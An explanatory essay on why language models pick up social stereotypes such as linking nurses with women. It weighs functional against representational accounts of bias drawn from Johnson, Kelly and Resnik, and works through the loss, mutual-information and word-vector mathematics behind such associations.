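# Why language models learn stereotypes from web text: functional and representational explanations

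## What a learned stereotype is, and two ways to explain it

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Developers train large models on enormous collections of web pages, books and other writing. From this material, the models learn grammar and facts, but also links between social groups and traits or occupations, such as nurses with women, engineers with men, and old people with trouble using computers. There are two main accounts of the form these links take inside a model. According to the representational explanation, the model stores a stereotype, and using it in computation biases the output. According to the functional explanation, the bias lies in how the model gets from input to output, and the model need not store the stereotype as an item. The difference matters for removing such a link, because deleting a stored stereotype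 only works if the model has one.

### From text to prediction

Suppose the text so far is "The nurse put down the phone because". The next word could be "she", "he", "they" or "the". A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word ("nurse" is usually one token, a rare surname three or four). The basic model is trained by next-token prediction, in which developers feed in real text and adjust the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next word was "she", a model that gave it a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.22, and a model that gave it 0.4 has a loss of about 0.92. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens, and a model has a lower loss when its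 probabilities favor the same continuations as the text.

Those internal numbers are the weights. A large model has billions of them, and they don't change while people use it. The model also computes hidden states, which change with every text. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer alters every vector, partly by adding information from earlier tokens. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "because" reflects little besides the word itself. Near the top, it must contain the information the model will use to predict the next token, which might include that the sentence has one person in it and that this person is a nurse. A last step turns that vector into probabilities for the next token.

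If "engineer" replaces "nurse" in the same sentence, the model's weights stay the same, but its hidden states change from that word onward. In a model that associates nurses with women and engineers with men, some probability moves from "she" to "he". This shift is a sign of a stereotyped association, which is a learned link between a social group and a trait or role that changes the model's output about members of the group. The link can run from occupation to gender, as in this sentence, or from gender to occupation, as when a text introduces a woman and then names her job.

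The chatbots most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers shape how the model answers, for instance by asking people to compare pairs of answers and training the model toward the ones they prefer. A post-trained model may well write "they" for the nurse, but it could still have the association. Post-training adjusts the weights learned from next-token prediction, and it may have removed the association, weakened it, or only trained the model not to express it in the kinds of text the raters saw.

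### Meaning, statistics and unfair generalisation

Given "The widow put down the phone because", a good model assigns "she" a much higher probability than "he". No one would call that a stereotype, because being a woman is part of what "widow" means. The preference for "she" after "nurse" reflects a social statistic instead. The word applies equally well to men, but in most countries most nurses are women, so a reader who guesses "she" will usually be right. Other generalisations are false, such as the idea that women lack a talent for abstract thought. Even an accurate generalisation can be used unfairly, as when a screening tool marks down a woman's application for an engineering post because most engineers are men.

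Adding information helps to distinguish a statistical link between a word and a gender from one that is part of the word's meaning. If a model treats the link between "nurse" and "she" as a statistic, a default that gives way to better evidence, then "My brother is a nurse" should bring the probability of "she" in the next sentence close to zero. "My brother is a widow" reads as a mistake or a joke, because "widow" means a woman. A link that still skews the output after the text has made the person's gender clear is worse than a default.

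If "she" tends to follow, the model lowers its loss by expecting "she", whichever of these kinds of link is responsible. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson shows how little we can infer from the data alone. She imagines a programmer who wants to classify people as good or bad with computers, and whose training examples label most old people "bad". The programmer may have collected her examples at a library on an afternoon when high-schoolers were teaching social media to residents of an assisted-living home. She may have labelled old people "bad" out of prejudice, regardless of their ability. Or the sample may be fair and the pattern real, perhaps because of how society has treated the old. A program trained on the examples would learn the same association between age and ability in all three cases.

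Web text adds a further gap, because the nurses people write about are not a representative sample of nurses. Judging whether a link is accurate or fair therefore requires looking at the world and at how people use the model. The two explanations disagree about how the model holds the link, which is a separate question.

### The stored stereotype

Philosophers and psychologists worked on the human version of this question first, and many of them looked for something stored in the mind. Del Pinal and Spaulding (2018), in *Conceptual Centrality and Implicit Bias*, start by asking how our representations of social categories encode biases, and so assume that they do. Johnson (2023), in *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias*, reports and disputes a general consensus among philosophers that implicit biases must be propositional, meaning that they must have content that could be true or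 false, like that of a sentence.

A stereotype is easiest to see in explicit reasoning. In Johnson's example, a man helps his colleague Jan join a Zoom call. When someone asks why, he answers that Jan is elderly and that elderly people are bad with computers. He concludes from these two premises that Jan is bad with computers. The stereotype is the general premise about elderly people, and without it his conclusion wouldn't follow from Jan's age.

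A representation is a pattern in a language model's internal vectors that carries information about something and is available to later computation. The representational explanation is roughly that the model has a representation linking nursing to women. On this account, the word "nurse" activates the pattern, and later layers use it to choose a pronoun in one text, a first name in another, and the gender of a noun in a French translation. This would explain why the same slant appears in tasks that otherwise have little in common, and it gives engineers a place to intervene. But if the representation exists, researchers should be able to find it.

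### Johnson's functional account

*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) opens with an example in which Mary applies to three graduate programs in mathematics and is rejected by all of them. The first evaluator, Mr. T, has written a series of books arguing that women are by nature worse at abstract, logical thinking. The second, Ms. O, professes egalitarian principles but just finds that Mary seems less suitable, for reasons she does not state and could not defend. The third program leaves the decision to MatGPT, software trained on past admissions data about which students went on to successful careers in mathematics.

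Mr. T fits the stored-stereotype picture perfectly. Ms. O fits it if she has an unconscious belief or association about women and mathematics. MatGPT is harder to fit because, as Johnson describes it, the program computes a simple measure of similarity between the applicant and earlier cases, and most of the earlier successes were men. In *Algorithmic Bias*, she works through a toy version that uses k-nearest neighbours. The program orders the people in its training data by age, each already labelled "good" or "bad" with computers. To judge a new person, it finds the k people closest in age, say five, and assigns the label most of them have. An older person's nearest neighbours are also older, and most of them are labelled "bad", so the new person gets that label too.

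The code calculates distances and takes a vote. Johnson points out that the same code can sort skis from snowboards by length and width. No line of it mentions elderly people, yet the program behaves as if it contained the rule that they are bad with computers. Johnson calls this kind of bias truly implicit.

Johnson argues against representationalism about bias, which identifies a bias with a stereotype or attitude that someone harbours. Representationalists treat Mr. T as the standard case and model everyone else on him, but Johnson thinks he is a marginal case. Representationalism has no good way to count MatGPT as biased. Representationalists also overlook the possibility that Ms. O has no hidden belief, and that her thinking instead resembles the neighbour vote, run over the mathematicians she has met. The usual explanation for why a content escapes awareness is that it sits in a subsystem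 below awareness. Johnson adds that a content can also escape awareness because it exists only as a pattern in how a person uses her other, conscious states. Her example, which goes back to Daniel Dennett, is a chess player who knows every move she makes but is baffled when her opponent complains that she is always scheming to get her queen out early.

Johnson argues that the three evaluators share the job their bias does, rather than a common state. Evidence nearly always fits more than one conclusion, which philosophers call underdetermination, so something has to favor one conclusion over the others. The standard example comes from vision. A flat picture of shaded discs is consistent with bumps, hollows, or a flat page, but people see bumps and hollows because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The opposite assumption would better serve a deep-sea creature living over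 light that leaks up through cracks in the earth's mantle, and that creature would see the bumps as hollows and the hollows as bumps. Johnson counts the assumption about light as a bias, but she doesn't mean the word as a criticism. In her usage, "bias exists anywhere induction does". Tom Mitchell, a pioneer of machine learning, had argued much the same about algorithms in 1980, when he wrote that a program can't generalize from the cases it has learned to new ones without some inductive bias.

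Johnson (2024) sets three conditions for social bias in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*. The bias responds to underdetermination, takes as input states that place an individual, rightly or wrongly, in a social group, and systematically produces states that pair the individual with a feature stereotypical of that group. In *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias*, she gives the example of a man who dislikes Jan because he dislikes elderly people. The bias-input is "Jan is elderly", the bias-output is "I dislike Jan", and the bias-construct is whatever leads from the input to the output. She notes that a similar division works for stereotypes, so in the Zoom example the output would be that Jan is bad with computers. Strictly speaking, the bias is the construct. The account leaves open what the construct consists of, which could be a belief, a chain of associations, or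 a similarity rule over old cases.

Johnson stresses that this openness has practical consequences. Someone may think men are dangerous because they believe men share some inner essence that makes them so. In perception, the same assumption may rest only on a correlation, picked up from films and news, that makes an ambiguous object in a man's hand look like a weapon. The input and output are the same in both cases. But argument might change the belief and would hardly affect the perceptual habit, for which Johnson recommends practice with counter-stereotypical examples. She thinks social bias is so stubborn because removing one can leave the other intact.

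If programmers stop a lending program from using race, it can still use zip codes as a proxy, since in segregated cities they carry much of the same information. The program is designed to find the best predictors, so without race it turns to features that correlate with race. Johnson adds that blocking proxies can make its predictions less accurate, because in a society with a history of discrimination they are often among the best predictors available.

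Thomas Kelly rejects the neutral starting point. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, he treats bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the harmless example of a biased coin, which departs from the standard set by fair coins. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) argues, in reply to Johnson, that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. On his view, whether a language model's association is a bias depends on the norm applied. Predicting "she" after "nurse" does not depart from the goal of predicting web text, but it may depart from a norm of not judging people by their group. Kelly's account helps determine which associations count as bias, but it does not explain how a model holds them.

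### From an admissions program to a language model

Despite its name, MatGPT is an imaginary admissions program and writes no text. Applying Johnson's account to language models is an extension that needs some defence.

Johnson offers some support for this. She lists people typing "male" after "doctor" as one of the regularities that algorithms pick up. She also notes that deep neural networks, which include language models, are less likely than simple programs to end up with anything close to an explicit stereotype rule, but still show problematic biases. The nurse sentence fits her scheme fairly well. The text doesn't settle the pronoun, the input gives a person's occupation, and the output refers to that person as a woman.

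Her remark about neural networks is a judgement of plausibility, though, and there is a reason to doubt it. The neighbour program stores its training cases and consults them for each decision, so it does not need to summarise them. A language model cannot store trillions of tokens this way. It has to compress them into a far smaller set of weights, which favours parts that can be reused. Gender matters for pronouns, names, kinship words, clothing, and agreement in dozens of languages, so a model would use its weights efficiently if it computed gender once and used the result in many later steps. The analogy with MatGPT is therefore weakest on the point where the two explanations differ, and only evidence from inside actual models can make up for that weakness.

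The functional account also faces a difficulty about inputs, because it still involves representation: Johnson insists that the input and output states have content. She considers Mark, who reads only papers with many citations and so ends up reading mostly men, without ever registering an author's name or gender. She does not find it obvious that Mark has a bias against women. Yet in *Varieties of Bias* she allows that Dr. R, who evaluates people using only standardised test scores, may exhibit a form of gender bias, provided that unequal access to preparation explains both the lower scores and why his method excludes women. The two verdicts are perhaps compatible, since the explanation in Dr. R's case lies in the wider discrimination. But they leave it unclear what to say about a language model that responds to a hobby or a neighbourhood and never represents the group.

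Johnson offers a way to tell which kind of case one has. A bias directed at a group will also affect people whom the biased party mistakes for members. One could test for this in a language model by keeping the facts about a person fixed and changing only the cue to group membership, such as a first name. If the output follows the cue even when it is misleading, then a feature that merely correlates with group membership cannot fully explain the bias.

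### The collapse objection

A sceptic may think the contrast between functional and representational bias is merely verbal. Everything a network does depends on its weights. If training on web text made a model prefer "she" after "nurse", some change in the weights is responsible, and we could call that change the stored stereotype. The same argument seems to apply to the neighbour program, because its bias depends on its table of examples, which is a very clear case of storage. On this view, every functional bias is also a representational one.

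The objection proves too much, because if "represents" covers any physical trace from which one could work something out, it covers almost everything. In *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias*, Johnson gives the example of a rock, whose shadow carries information about the time of day. Nobody would say that the rock represents the time. The weights of a biased model certainly carry information about the text that shaped them, but the dispute is over whether they do more than carry that information.

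Johnson's discussion of colour vision shows what "more" could be. When a white berry lies under blue light, mostly blue light reaches the eye. The visual system subtracts the surrounding blue, so the person sees a white berry. The person can use the content of that perception to name the berry, reach for it, or compare it with another. The assumption that the lighting is uniform can't be used in these ways. It shows up only in how the visual system does the subtraction, and researchers discover it by arranging scenes in which the subtraction goes wrong. She makes a similar distinction in a leading psychological model of implicit bias, in which seeing an elderly person activates the concept *elderly*, which activates *frail* and *forgetful*, which together produce a bad feeling. The concepts have content, but theorists do not usually take the links that pass activation between them to represent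 anything.

In a language model, experimenters can test this contrast. A stored stereotype would be a pattern that can be read out of the hidden states and that many later computations use, so changing it would change all their results. A built-in tendency would consist in how the layers transform vectors. One layer might raise a pronoun's score when a job title appears, and another might separately favour certain first names, without drawing on a common source. Both arrangements are in the weights, as the sceptic says, but they would respond differently to the same intervention.

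A cautious author might not draw the distinction more sharply than this reply justifies, and Johnson's own material supports that caution.

The difference between a tendency and a stored item is one of degree, with no obvious point at which one becomes the other. A pattern might be readable only with a powerful classifier, or five computations might use it while fifty do not.

The functional explanation also covers the cases that the representational one describes. Mr. T has a stored stereotype, and Johnson counts him as biased along with the others. Finding a stored stereotype inside a language model would therefore be consistent with her account, and would show how that particular model fills the role she describes. Experiments can decide only whether a given bias depends on a shared stored item or on tendencies without one.

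Even a successful search for a represented stereotype can mislead. Johnson discusses experiments in which people predict their own scores on a test of implicit bias by attending to their gut reactions. She objects that a gut reaction is an output of the bias, so being aware of it gives no access to the construct that produced it. A researcher who finds "female" in the hidden state for "nurse" faces the same difficulty. The pattern may be the output of a built-in tendency in earlier layers to go from "nurse" to "female." A model could easily have both a tendency that produces this output and a representation that makes it available to later computation.

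### Two senses of "functional"

The word "functional" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Johnson uses it to describe the role a bias plays between input and output. It can also mean "useful", and a stereotyped association can be useful in training because predicting "she" after "nurse" lowers the loss. Her account also touches on usefulness, since she holds that biases arise in order to overcome underdetermination, and the closest equivalent to that purpose in a language model is lowering the loss.

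The functional explanation is a claim about the role an association plays in the model, and an association can play a role without being useful. One that helped with next-token prediction may continue to shape answers after post-training, when it no longer helps. A model may also overgeneralise from a few texts and acquire a slant that never improved its predictions much. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful bias follows inevitably from the way developers design these models. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether the model stores the bias as a distinct item.

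Fairness researchers use "representational harm" to mean the damage that demeaning or stereotyped portrayals do to a group. The term is unrelated to representational explanations. A model can cause such harm whether or not it stores a stereotype.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make different predictions only if the functional one takes its stronger form, which holds that no shared stored item produces the bias. Four observations can then help decide between them, though none is decisive alone. Decoding a stereotype from a model's hidden states is weak evidence that the bias comes from a stored stereotype, because a model need not use everything that a researcher can decode. Finding that one component contributes to the bias in many tasks is stronger evidence. If deleting that component removes the bias in all of them, the case for a stored stereotype is strong.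 If the bias returns through other components, that favours the functional explanation, though a model with two copies of the same stereotype would behave in much the same way.

| Observation | Stored stereotype (representational) | Built-in tendencies, no stored stereotype (functional) |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone read the stereotype from hidden states? | Yes, including the general link between group and trait | Perhaps the group and the finished conclusion, but not the link between them |
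| Does one component serve many tasks? | Yes; pronouns, names and translations all draw on it | Not necessarily; each task may have its own route |
| Does deleting it end the behaviour? | Yes, in every task that consults it | Only in some tasks, or only in part |
| Does the behaviour return by another route? | No, unless there is a second copy or further training restores it | Yes, often through features that correlate with the group |

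## Mathematical evidence: how predicting the next word produces associations

The next-token prediction objective is simple enough that one can calculate by hand how much linking nurses with women improves a model's predictions. The calculation gives less information about how the model represents that link internally. Work on word vectors gives some reason to expect a shared gender direction, and also suggests that deleting sentences that obviously link the two from the training text may do little to weaken the association.

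### What the loss rewards

Take one context, such as "The nurse put down the phone because", and suppose it occurs many times in a huge body of text. Let p(w) be the share of those occurrences in which the word w comes next, and q(w) the probability the model gives to w. The loss on a single token is −log q(w), so the average loss in this context is

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where Σ means adding up over the whole vocabulary. This average is the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting the same quantity, Σ p(w) log p(w), splits it in two:

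cross-entropy = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

The term before the plus sign is the entropy of the text. It measures how unpredictable the next word is even for someone who knows all the frequencies, and no model can change it. The other term is the divergence between text and model, which is never negative and is zero only when q(w) equals p(w) for every word. Training can therefore lower the loss only by shrinking the divergence, and the best possible predictor matches the text's conditional probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities of a language. As Resnik explains, developers instead measure cross-entropy on a very large sample of text.

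The loss penalises a model for overstating an association as well as for missing it. If "she" follows a given context in 90% of cases and "he" in the rest, a model that gives "she" a probability of 99% has a higher average loss than one that gives it 90%. A model that still favours female pronouns after "My brother is a nurse" has also failed to minimise the loss, perhaps because it is too small or was trained on too few such sentences.

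### The cost of ignoring an occupation

A model that ignores the context can do no better than predict each word at its overall frequency, and its loss is then the entropy of those frequencies. A perfect model that uses the context has a lower loss, and the difference is the mutual information between the context and the next word. If an otherwise perfect model ignores only one part of the context, its extra loss is the information that part adds about the next word once the rest is known.

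An invented example shows how much a model can reduce its loss by using the association between occupation and pronoun. Suppose a body of text mentions nurses and engineers equally often, in sentences that are otherwise alike, and a pronoun always comes next. "She" follows "nurse" 90% of the time and "engineer" 20% of the time, and "he" follows in all other cases. With logarithms to base 2, which give the loss in bits, a model that uses the occupation has an average loss of 0.47 bits per pronoun after "nurse" and 0.72 after "engineer", or 0.60 overall. A model that ignores occupation does best by giving "she" a probability of 55% every time, and its loss is 0.99 bits, about 0.40 bits higher. A model that always gave the two pronouns 50% each, which some people would consider fair, would have a loss of exactly 1 bit, only slightly more than the model that ignores occupation.

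So knowing the occupation removes 40% of the uncertainty about the pronoun, and a model that learns the association will predict the pronoun much better. Each such pronoun in the training text pushes the weights in much the same direction. If one token in 1,000 is a pronoun of this kind, a trillion tokens contain a billion of them.

Averaged over all tokens, though, blindness adds only 0.0004 bits per token to the loss. A loss of 3 bits per token would rise to 3.0004, a change an engineer would probably miss. A steady average loss is therefore poor evidence about whether a model still has the association or how well it now handles the affected sentences. The example also assumes that the removal changes nothing else, which real methods do not guarantee. In erasure experiments, mutual information also bounds what a model must lose when researchers delete a concept from its vectors.

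This calculation is the same however the model arrives at 90%. A gender pattern used by many layers would have the same loss as a collection of unrelated adjustments if both produced the same probabilities. To learn what form the association takes, we have to consider how a model fits so many statistics into a limited number of weights.

### From counts to word vectors

Mutual information is an average over many pairs of contexts and words. The value for a single pair is its pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

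PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Here P(x, y) is the probability that x and y appear together, and P(x) P(y) is what that probability would be if they appeared independently. A PMI of zero means that the two appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. In the invented example, the values in bits are:

| | she | he |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | +0.71 | −2.17 |
| engineer | −1.46 | +0.83 |

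Weighting each value by how often the pair occurs, and adding them up, gives the same 0.40 bits as before.

An older and simpler kind of language program learns PMI. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each word the same vector in every sentence. It moves through a text and pairs each word with the few words on either side. For each pair, it adjusts the two vectors to raise their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. It also pairs the word with k words drawn at random and lowers the dot product for those pairs. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that the dot product that best balances the two adjustments is the pair's PMI minus log k.

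Training word2vec therefore amounts to factorising a table of PMI values, which means finding short vectors whose dot products reproduce those values. The program never builds the table, which would have about 36 billion cells for the English Wikipedia vocabulary that Levy and Goldberg used.

Vectors with a few hundred entries can't hold every cell separately, so words with similar rows end up with similar vectors. In the small table above, if "nurse" and "she" each get the number 1 and "engineer" and "he" each get −1, multiplying a job's number by a pronoun's gives 1 for the pairs that go together and −1 for the pairs that don't. One number per word is therefore enough to get all four signs right. That number already works as a crude gender axis, with "nurse" on the same side as "she".

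The exact result holds only for vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table. With shorter vectors, word2vec fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. In Levy and Goldberg's tests, vectors with 1,000 entries missed the best possible value of the training objective by 6% to 7%, and some shorter ones missed it by more than 30%.

### Why gender becomes a direction

In many sets of word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if the step from masculine to feminine were the same for every pair of words. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives this pattern from a simplified model of text in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not, adjective or noun. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words appear together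 by its own factor, regardless of the words' other attributes.

PMI is a logarithm, so it turns this product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. Eight attributes allow 256 words and a PMI table with 65,536 cells, but nine patterns are enough to reproduce the table, one constant and one for each attribute. These patterns are the table's leading eigenvectors, and each one's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. In the simplest case, where each attribute is as common as its opposite, the gender eigenvector has one value for all feminine words and the opposite value for all masculine ones. Word vectors built from these patterns have a gender direction, and king minus man plus woman equals queen exactly.

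The model also explains an odd finding by Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues from 2020. They removed from a corpus the sentences containing both members of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies still worked. In the simplified model, twelve attributes give 4,096 words, and each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender. Setting the cells for all those pairs to zero changes 4,096 cells out of nearly 17 million. The size of this change is on the order of 64, the square root of 4,096, while the gender eigenvalue is on the order of 4,096, so the gender direction hardly moves. Korchinski and colleagues also set the cells for matching pairs to zero in a PMI table from Wikipedia, and accuracy on the analogies fell very little.

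They acknowledge that real words don't fit this model so neatly, and mention "bank", which has several unrelated meanings. The basic model also can't distinguish a stereotype from a definition. It treats a word as either feminine or not, although "queen" is feminine by definition and "nurse" only by statistics. If "nurse" appears mostly alongside feminine words, its vector acquires a feminine component in the same way as the vector for "queen" does. Real word vectors allow for degrees, so this component can be smaller for "nurse" than for "queen", but it lies along the same axis.

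The number that measures how far "nurse" leans along the gender axis is the closest these theories come to a stored stereotype. Any later computation that used the axis would pick up this lean. Word2vec has no later computation, since the vectors are its final product, and we can't tell from these theories whether the layers of a language model use such an axis.

### Indirect co-occurrence

A language model can associate two words that never appear together. Resnik gives the example of *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, which writers rarely mention in the same passage. Both often appear with "outnumbered", because the Paris insurgents in the novel and the Spartans at Thermopylae each faced far larger forces. A model that compresses its statistics can connect the two through this shared word, or through longer chains of words. Similarly, a model could associate "nurse" with women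 even if the word never occurred near "she" in the corpus, provided it occurred near "midwife" and "maternity", which do occur near "she".

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, demonstrated the effect with the months of the year. Word vectors tend to arrange the months in a circle, in calendar order. The researchers took a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words from Wikipedia and blanked out every cell that paired one month with another, but the circle remained. Seasonal words had supplied the missing information, since "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

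Their explanation also implies that the circle should disappear if enough of the seasonal vocabulary is removed, because the eigenvalues behind it grow with the number of seasonal words, while the blanked-out cells remain a twelve-by-twelve block. If gender works the same way, deleting every sentence that contains both "nurse" and "she" should leave much of the association between "nurse" and women in place, but changing many gendered contexts at once should weaken it. Corpus studies can test this by altering the training text.

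Deleting the pronoun sentences might have a larger effect than the theory predicts. The argument from the number of cells treats all cells alike, but word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs, and "she" and "he" are among the most common words in English.

### Which words can follow which contexts

Word2vec learns from unordered neighbours, whereas a language model predicts the next word from the whole preceding text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse the language model's objective. They begin with a table that has a row for each word in the vocabulary and a column for each context in the training text. A cell contains 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. They then centre each column by subtracting its average. If 4 words out of 1,000 follow a context, their cells become 0.996 and the others become −0.004.

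A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits such a table into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern consists of a score for every word, a score for every context, and a singular value that measures how much the pattern contributes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call these patterns concepts and illustrate them with artificial sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is", completed by a plant or an animal. The largest pattern gives animals positive scores and plants negative ones, and separates the contexts in the same way. The next separates mammals from other animals. Under the paper's assumptions, a model trained for long enough arranges its vectors for words and contexts according to these patterns, although it never receives the table or the categories.

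The results are less tidy on real text. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis applied the method to small samples from two text collections, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts each, the individual patterns often had no clear meaning. Combinations of five to seven patterns picked out recognisable groups, including past-tense verbs, months and proper names.

The model learns larger patterns first. For a simplified loss based on squared errors, the time a pattern takes to emerge is inversely proportional to its singular value, so a pattern with twice the value emerges in half the time. Zhao and Thrampoulidis did not prove this for cross-entropy, but they observed the same order in a two-layer transformer, a very small version of the network behind current language models. It could tell animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data, and it learned finer properties, such as living in water, between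 the 40th and the 200th. Gender affects so many pronouns and names that it is plausibly one of the larger patterns in web text. If so, a model would learn it before most facts about particular occupations.

### Testing the assumptions

The theory is seriously limited as an explanation of stereotypes because its table ignores how often a word follows a context. In the invented example, both pronouns follow both occupations, so the columns for "nurse" and "engineer" are identical and the difference between 90% and 20% is lost. A trained model's scores still reflect that difference. After "nurse", the score for "she" should exceed the score for "he" by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. But as training continues, the gap between the scores of words that can follow a context and words that never do keeps growing, and this gap determines the geometry that Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe.

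Longer contexts recover some of the frequency information because most of them occur only once. A hundred different sentences about nurses might give ninety columns where only "she" follows and ten where only "he" does. But the theory also assumes that training can choose the vector for each context freely, as if the network could compute any vector from any text, so nothing connects the hundred sentences through the word they share. Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that shorter stretches of each text also have columns, which restores some of the common structure. Still, a real model computes all its context vectors with the same weights, which is how an association learned from old sentences can affect a new one. The theory leaves out the computation from input to hidden state, which is where the functional explanation locates the bias.

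It also assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), the vectors have 768 entries and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that a model whose vectors are too short keeps the largest patterns and drops the rest. A preliminary test supported this, though it used synthetic data and squared error. But they also found meaningful groups of words in GPT-2's vectors, so the assumption may matter less than it seems.

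Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, keep both the frequencies and the shared weights. They study a transformer that starts from very small random weights and trains on ordinary text with the ordinary loss. Early in training, its weights stay close to formulas that combine three statistics of the text:

- how often one token comes directly after another
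- how similar the tokens before two words are, which makes "car" and "truck" nearly interchangeable
- how often a token appears anywhere in the text leading up to another

In the nurse sentence, these formulas multiply the weights that carry information forward from "nurse" by the weights that produce the final scores. The product raises the scores of words that tend to follow a mention of nurses, and of words interchangeable with those. "She" and "he" come after many of the same words, so a model at this stage would probably give them similar scores and distinguish them later.

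The formulas are the same for every layer, so at this point in training the link between "nurse" and "she" is a tendency spread over the whole network, with no central item that the layers all use. This favours the functional explanation, but only for the beginning of training, because the layers later develop differently. The proof also leaves out the feed-forward parts of real transformers and uses vectors as long as the vocabulary. Im and colleagues report that the match with the formulas lasted beyond the early stage in their experiments, and that the same statistics correlated with the behaviour of a real language model.

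### How far the results reach real language models

The theories based on co-occurrence work surprisingly well outside the setting in which they were proved. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months, an open curve for historical years and a rough map of the US states for word vectors, then found similar shapes in the internal vectors of large language models.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extended the approach to nested categories, such as birds within animals. Nava and Wyart found that words closer together in the hierarchy of WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind, appear together more often. From this they predicted that the main patterns in word vectors would separate plants from animals before separating birds from fish. The prediction held for word2vec vectors and for the vectors that Gemma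 2B, a small Google model, uses to score possible next tokens. In both cases the match was substantially better than with shuffled labels.

Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier explained this geometry by the operations it makes possible, such as switching from "bird" to "fish" without changing "animal". Nava and Wyart produced nearly the same arrangement from co-occurrence alone, and they conclude that it "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Similarly, we would expect the statistics of text to produce a clear gender direction in a model's vectors, so its existence is weak evidence that later layers use it.

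Neither paper measured stereotypes, and both theories concern single words outside any sentence. A language model's response to "My brother is a nurse" depends on how its layers combine the words. Karkada and colleagues observed an effect of context with "May", which can be a month or a verb. When a prompt made clear that it meant the month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer, but they have no theory of how that happens. The mathematics of co-occurrence therefore explains fairly well which associations a word brings into the network, but little of what the network then does with them.

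### Resnik's argument that harmful bias is inevitable

Resnik argues that the training objective makes harmful bias inevitable. He compares three true statements about nurses: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, and the other two are statistical. It is fine to use blue clothing to guess who on a hospital ward is a nurse. But it would be inappropriate to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if that were statistically true.

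In a training corpus, all of these appear only as frequencies. "Nurse" occurs more often with "hospital" than with "theater" because of its meaning, and more often with "she" because of how society is arranged. The cross-entropy loss has no term that distinguishes these reasons. Resnik adds that a model can only predict text this well by capturing much of what produced it, including the writers' grammar, their knowledge of the physical world, and their prejudices. He concludes that the model has no basis for distinguishing the three kinds of statement.

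The conflict is sharper under his own measure of harmful bias than in his description of it. The measure compares a model's output with the output it would give if its input left out the information it ought not to use. The printed formula takes the inverse of the divergence between the two, which would make the bias greatest when the model ignores that information. The divergence itself fits his description better. Suppose a model ought not to use occupation as a clue to gender. If it copies the text in the invented example, the average divergence is 0.40 bits, exactly the mutual information. Using occupation therefore lowers the model's loss by the same amount that it raises harmful bias under this measure.

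Resnik doubts that post-training can fix the problem. The usual method keeps a model close to its original version, because a model optimized only for human approval can end up writing gibberish that scores well. Developers must therefore weigh removing bias against losing useful knowledge, without being able to see how the two are connected. He compares the process to squeezing a balloon, which pushes air from one part into another. He would prefer models that separate a word's stable meaning from other features of the contexts where it appears.

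### What the objective leaves open

This argument is weakest in its step from the training objective to the trained model. Cross-entropy has no term for nouns and verbs either, yet models learn to tell them apart. They can learn any distinction that affects text enough, and the difference between what a word means and what it is only statistically associated with does. People write "male nurse" but hardly ever "male widow", so a model that treated nurses as female by definition would have a higher loss. Minimizing the loss therefore favors treating definitions differently from defaults.

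It is harder to see how a model would separate acceptable statistics from unacceptable ones, since blue clothes and dresses could appear equally often in text about nurses. But people also write about which assumptions are insulting, and a model has to learn something about the difference to predict that text. Resnik accepts that models can describe the difference, but answers that they can still fail to apply it elsewhere. He is right as far as the loss goes, because both statistics improve the prediction in an ordinary sentence about a nurse.

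He also concedes that he has no proof that trained models fail to encode these distinctions. He asks anyone who thinks they do for a counterargument, or for evidence beyond a model's answers to direct questions. That is a reasonable demand of someone who claims that models are free of bias, but it doesn't establish that bias is inevitable. His argument assumes a general-purpose model trained on a huge and largely unselected body of text, and he grants that the conclusion could change if developers chose the text more carefully or trained on more than text.

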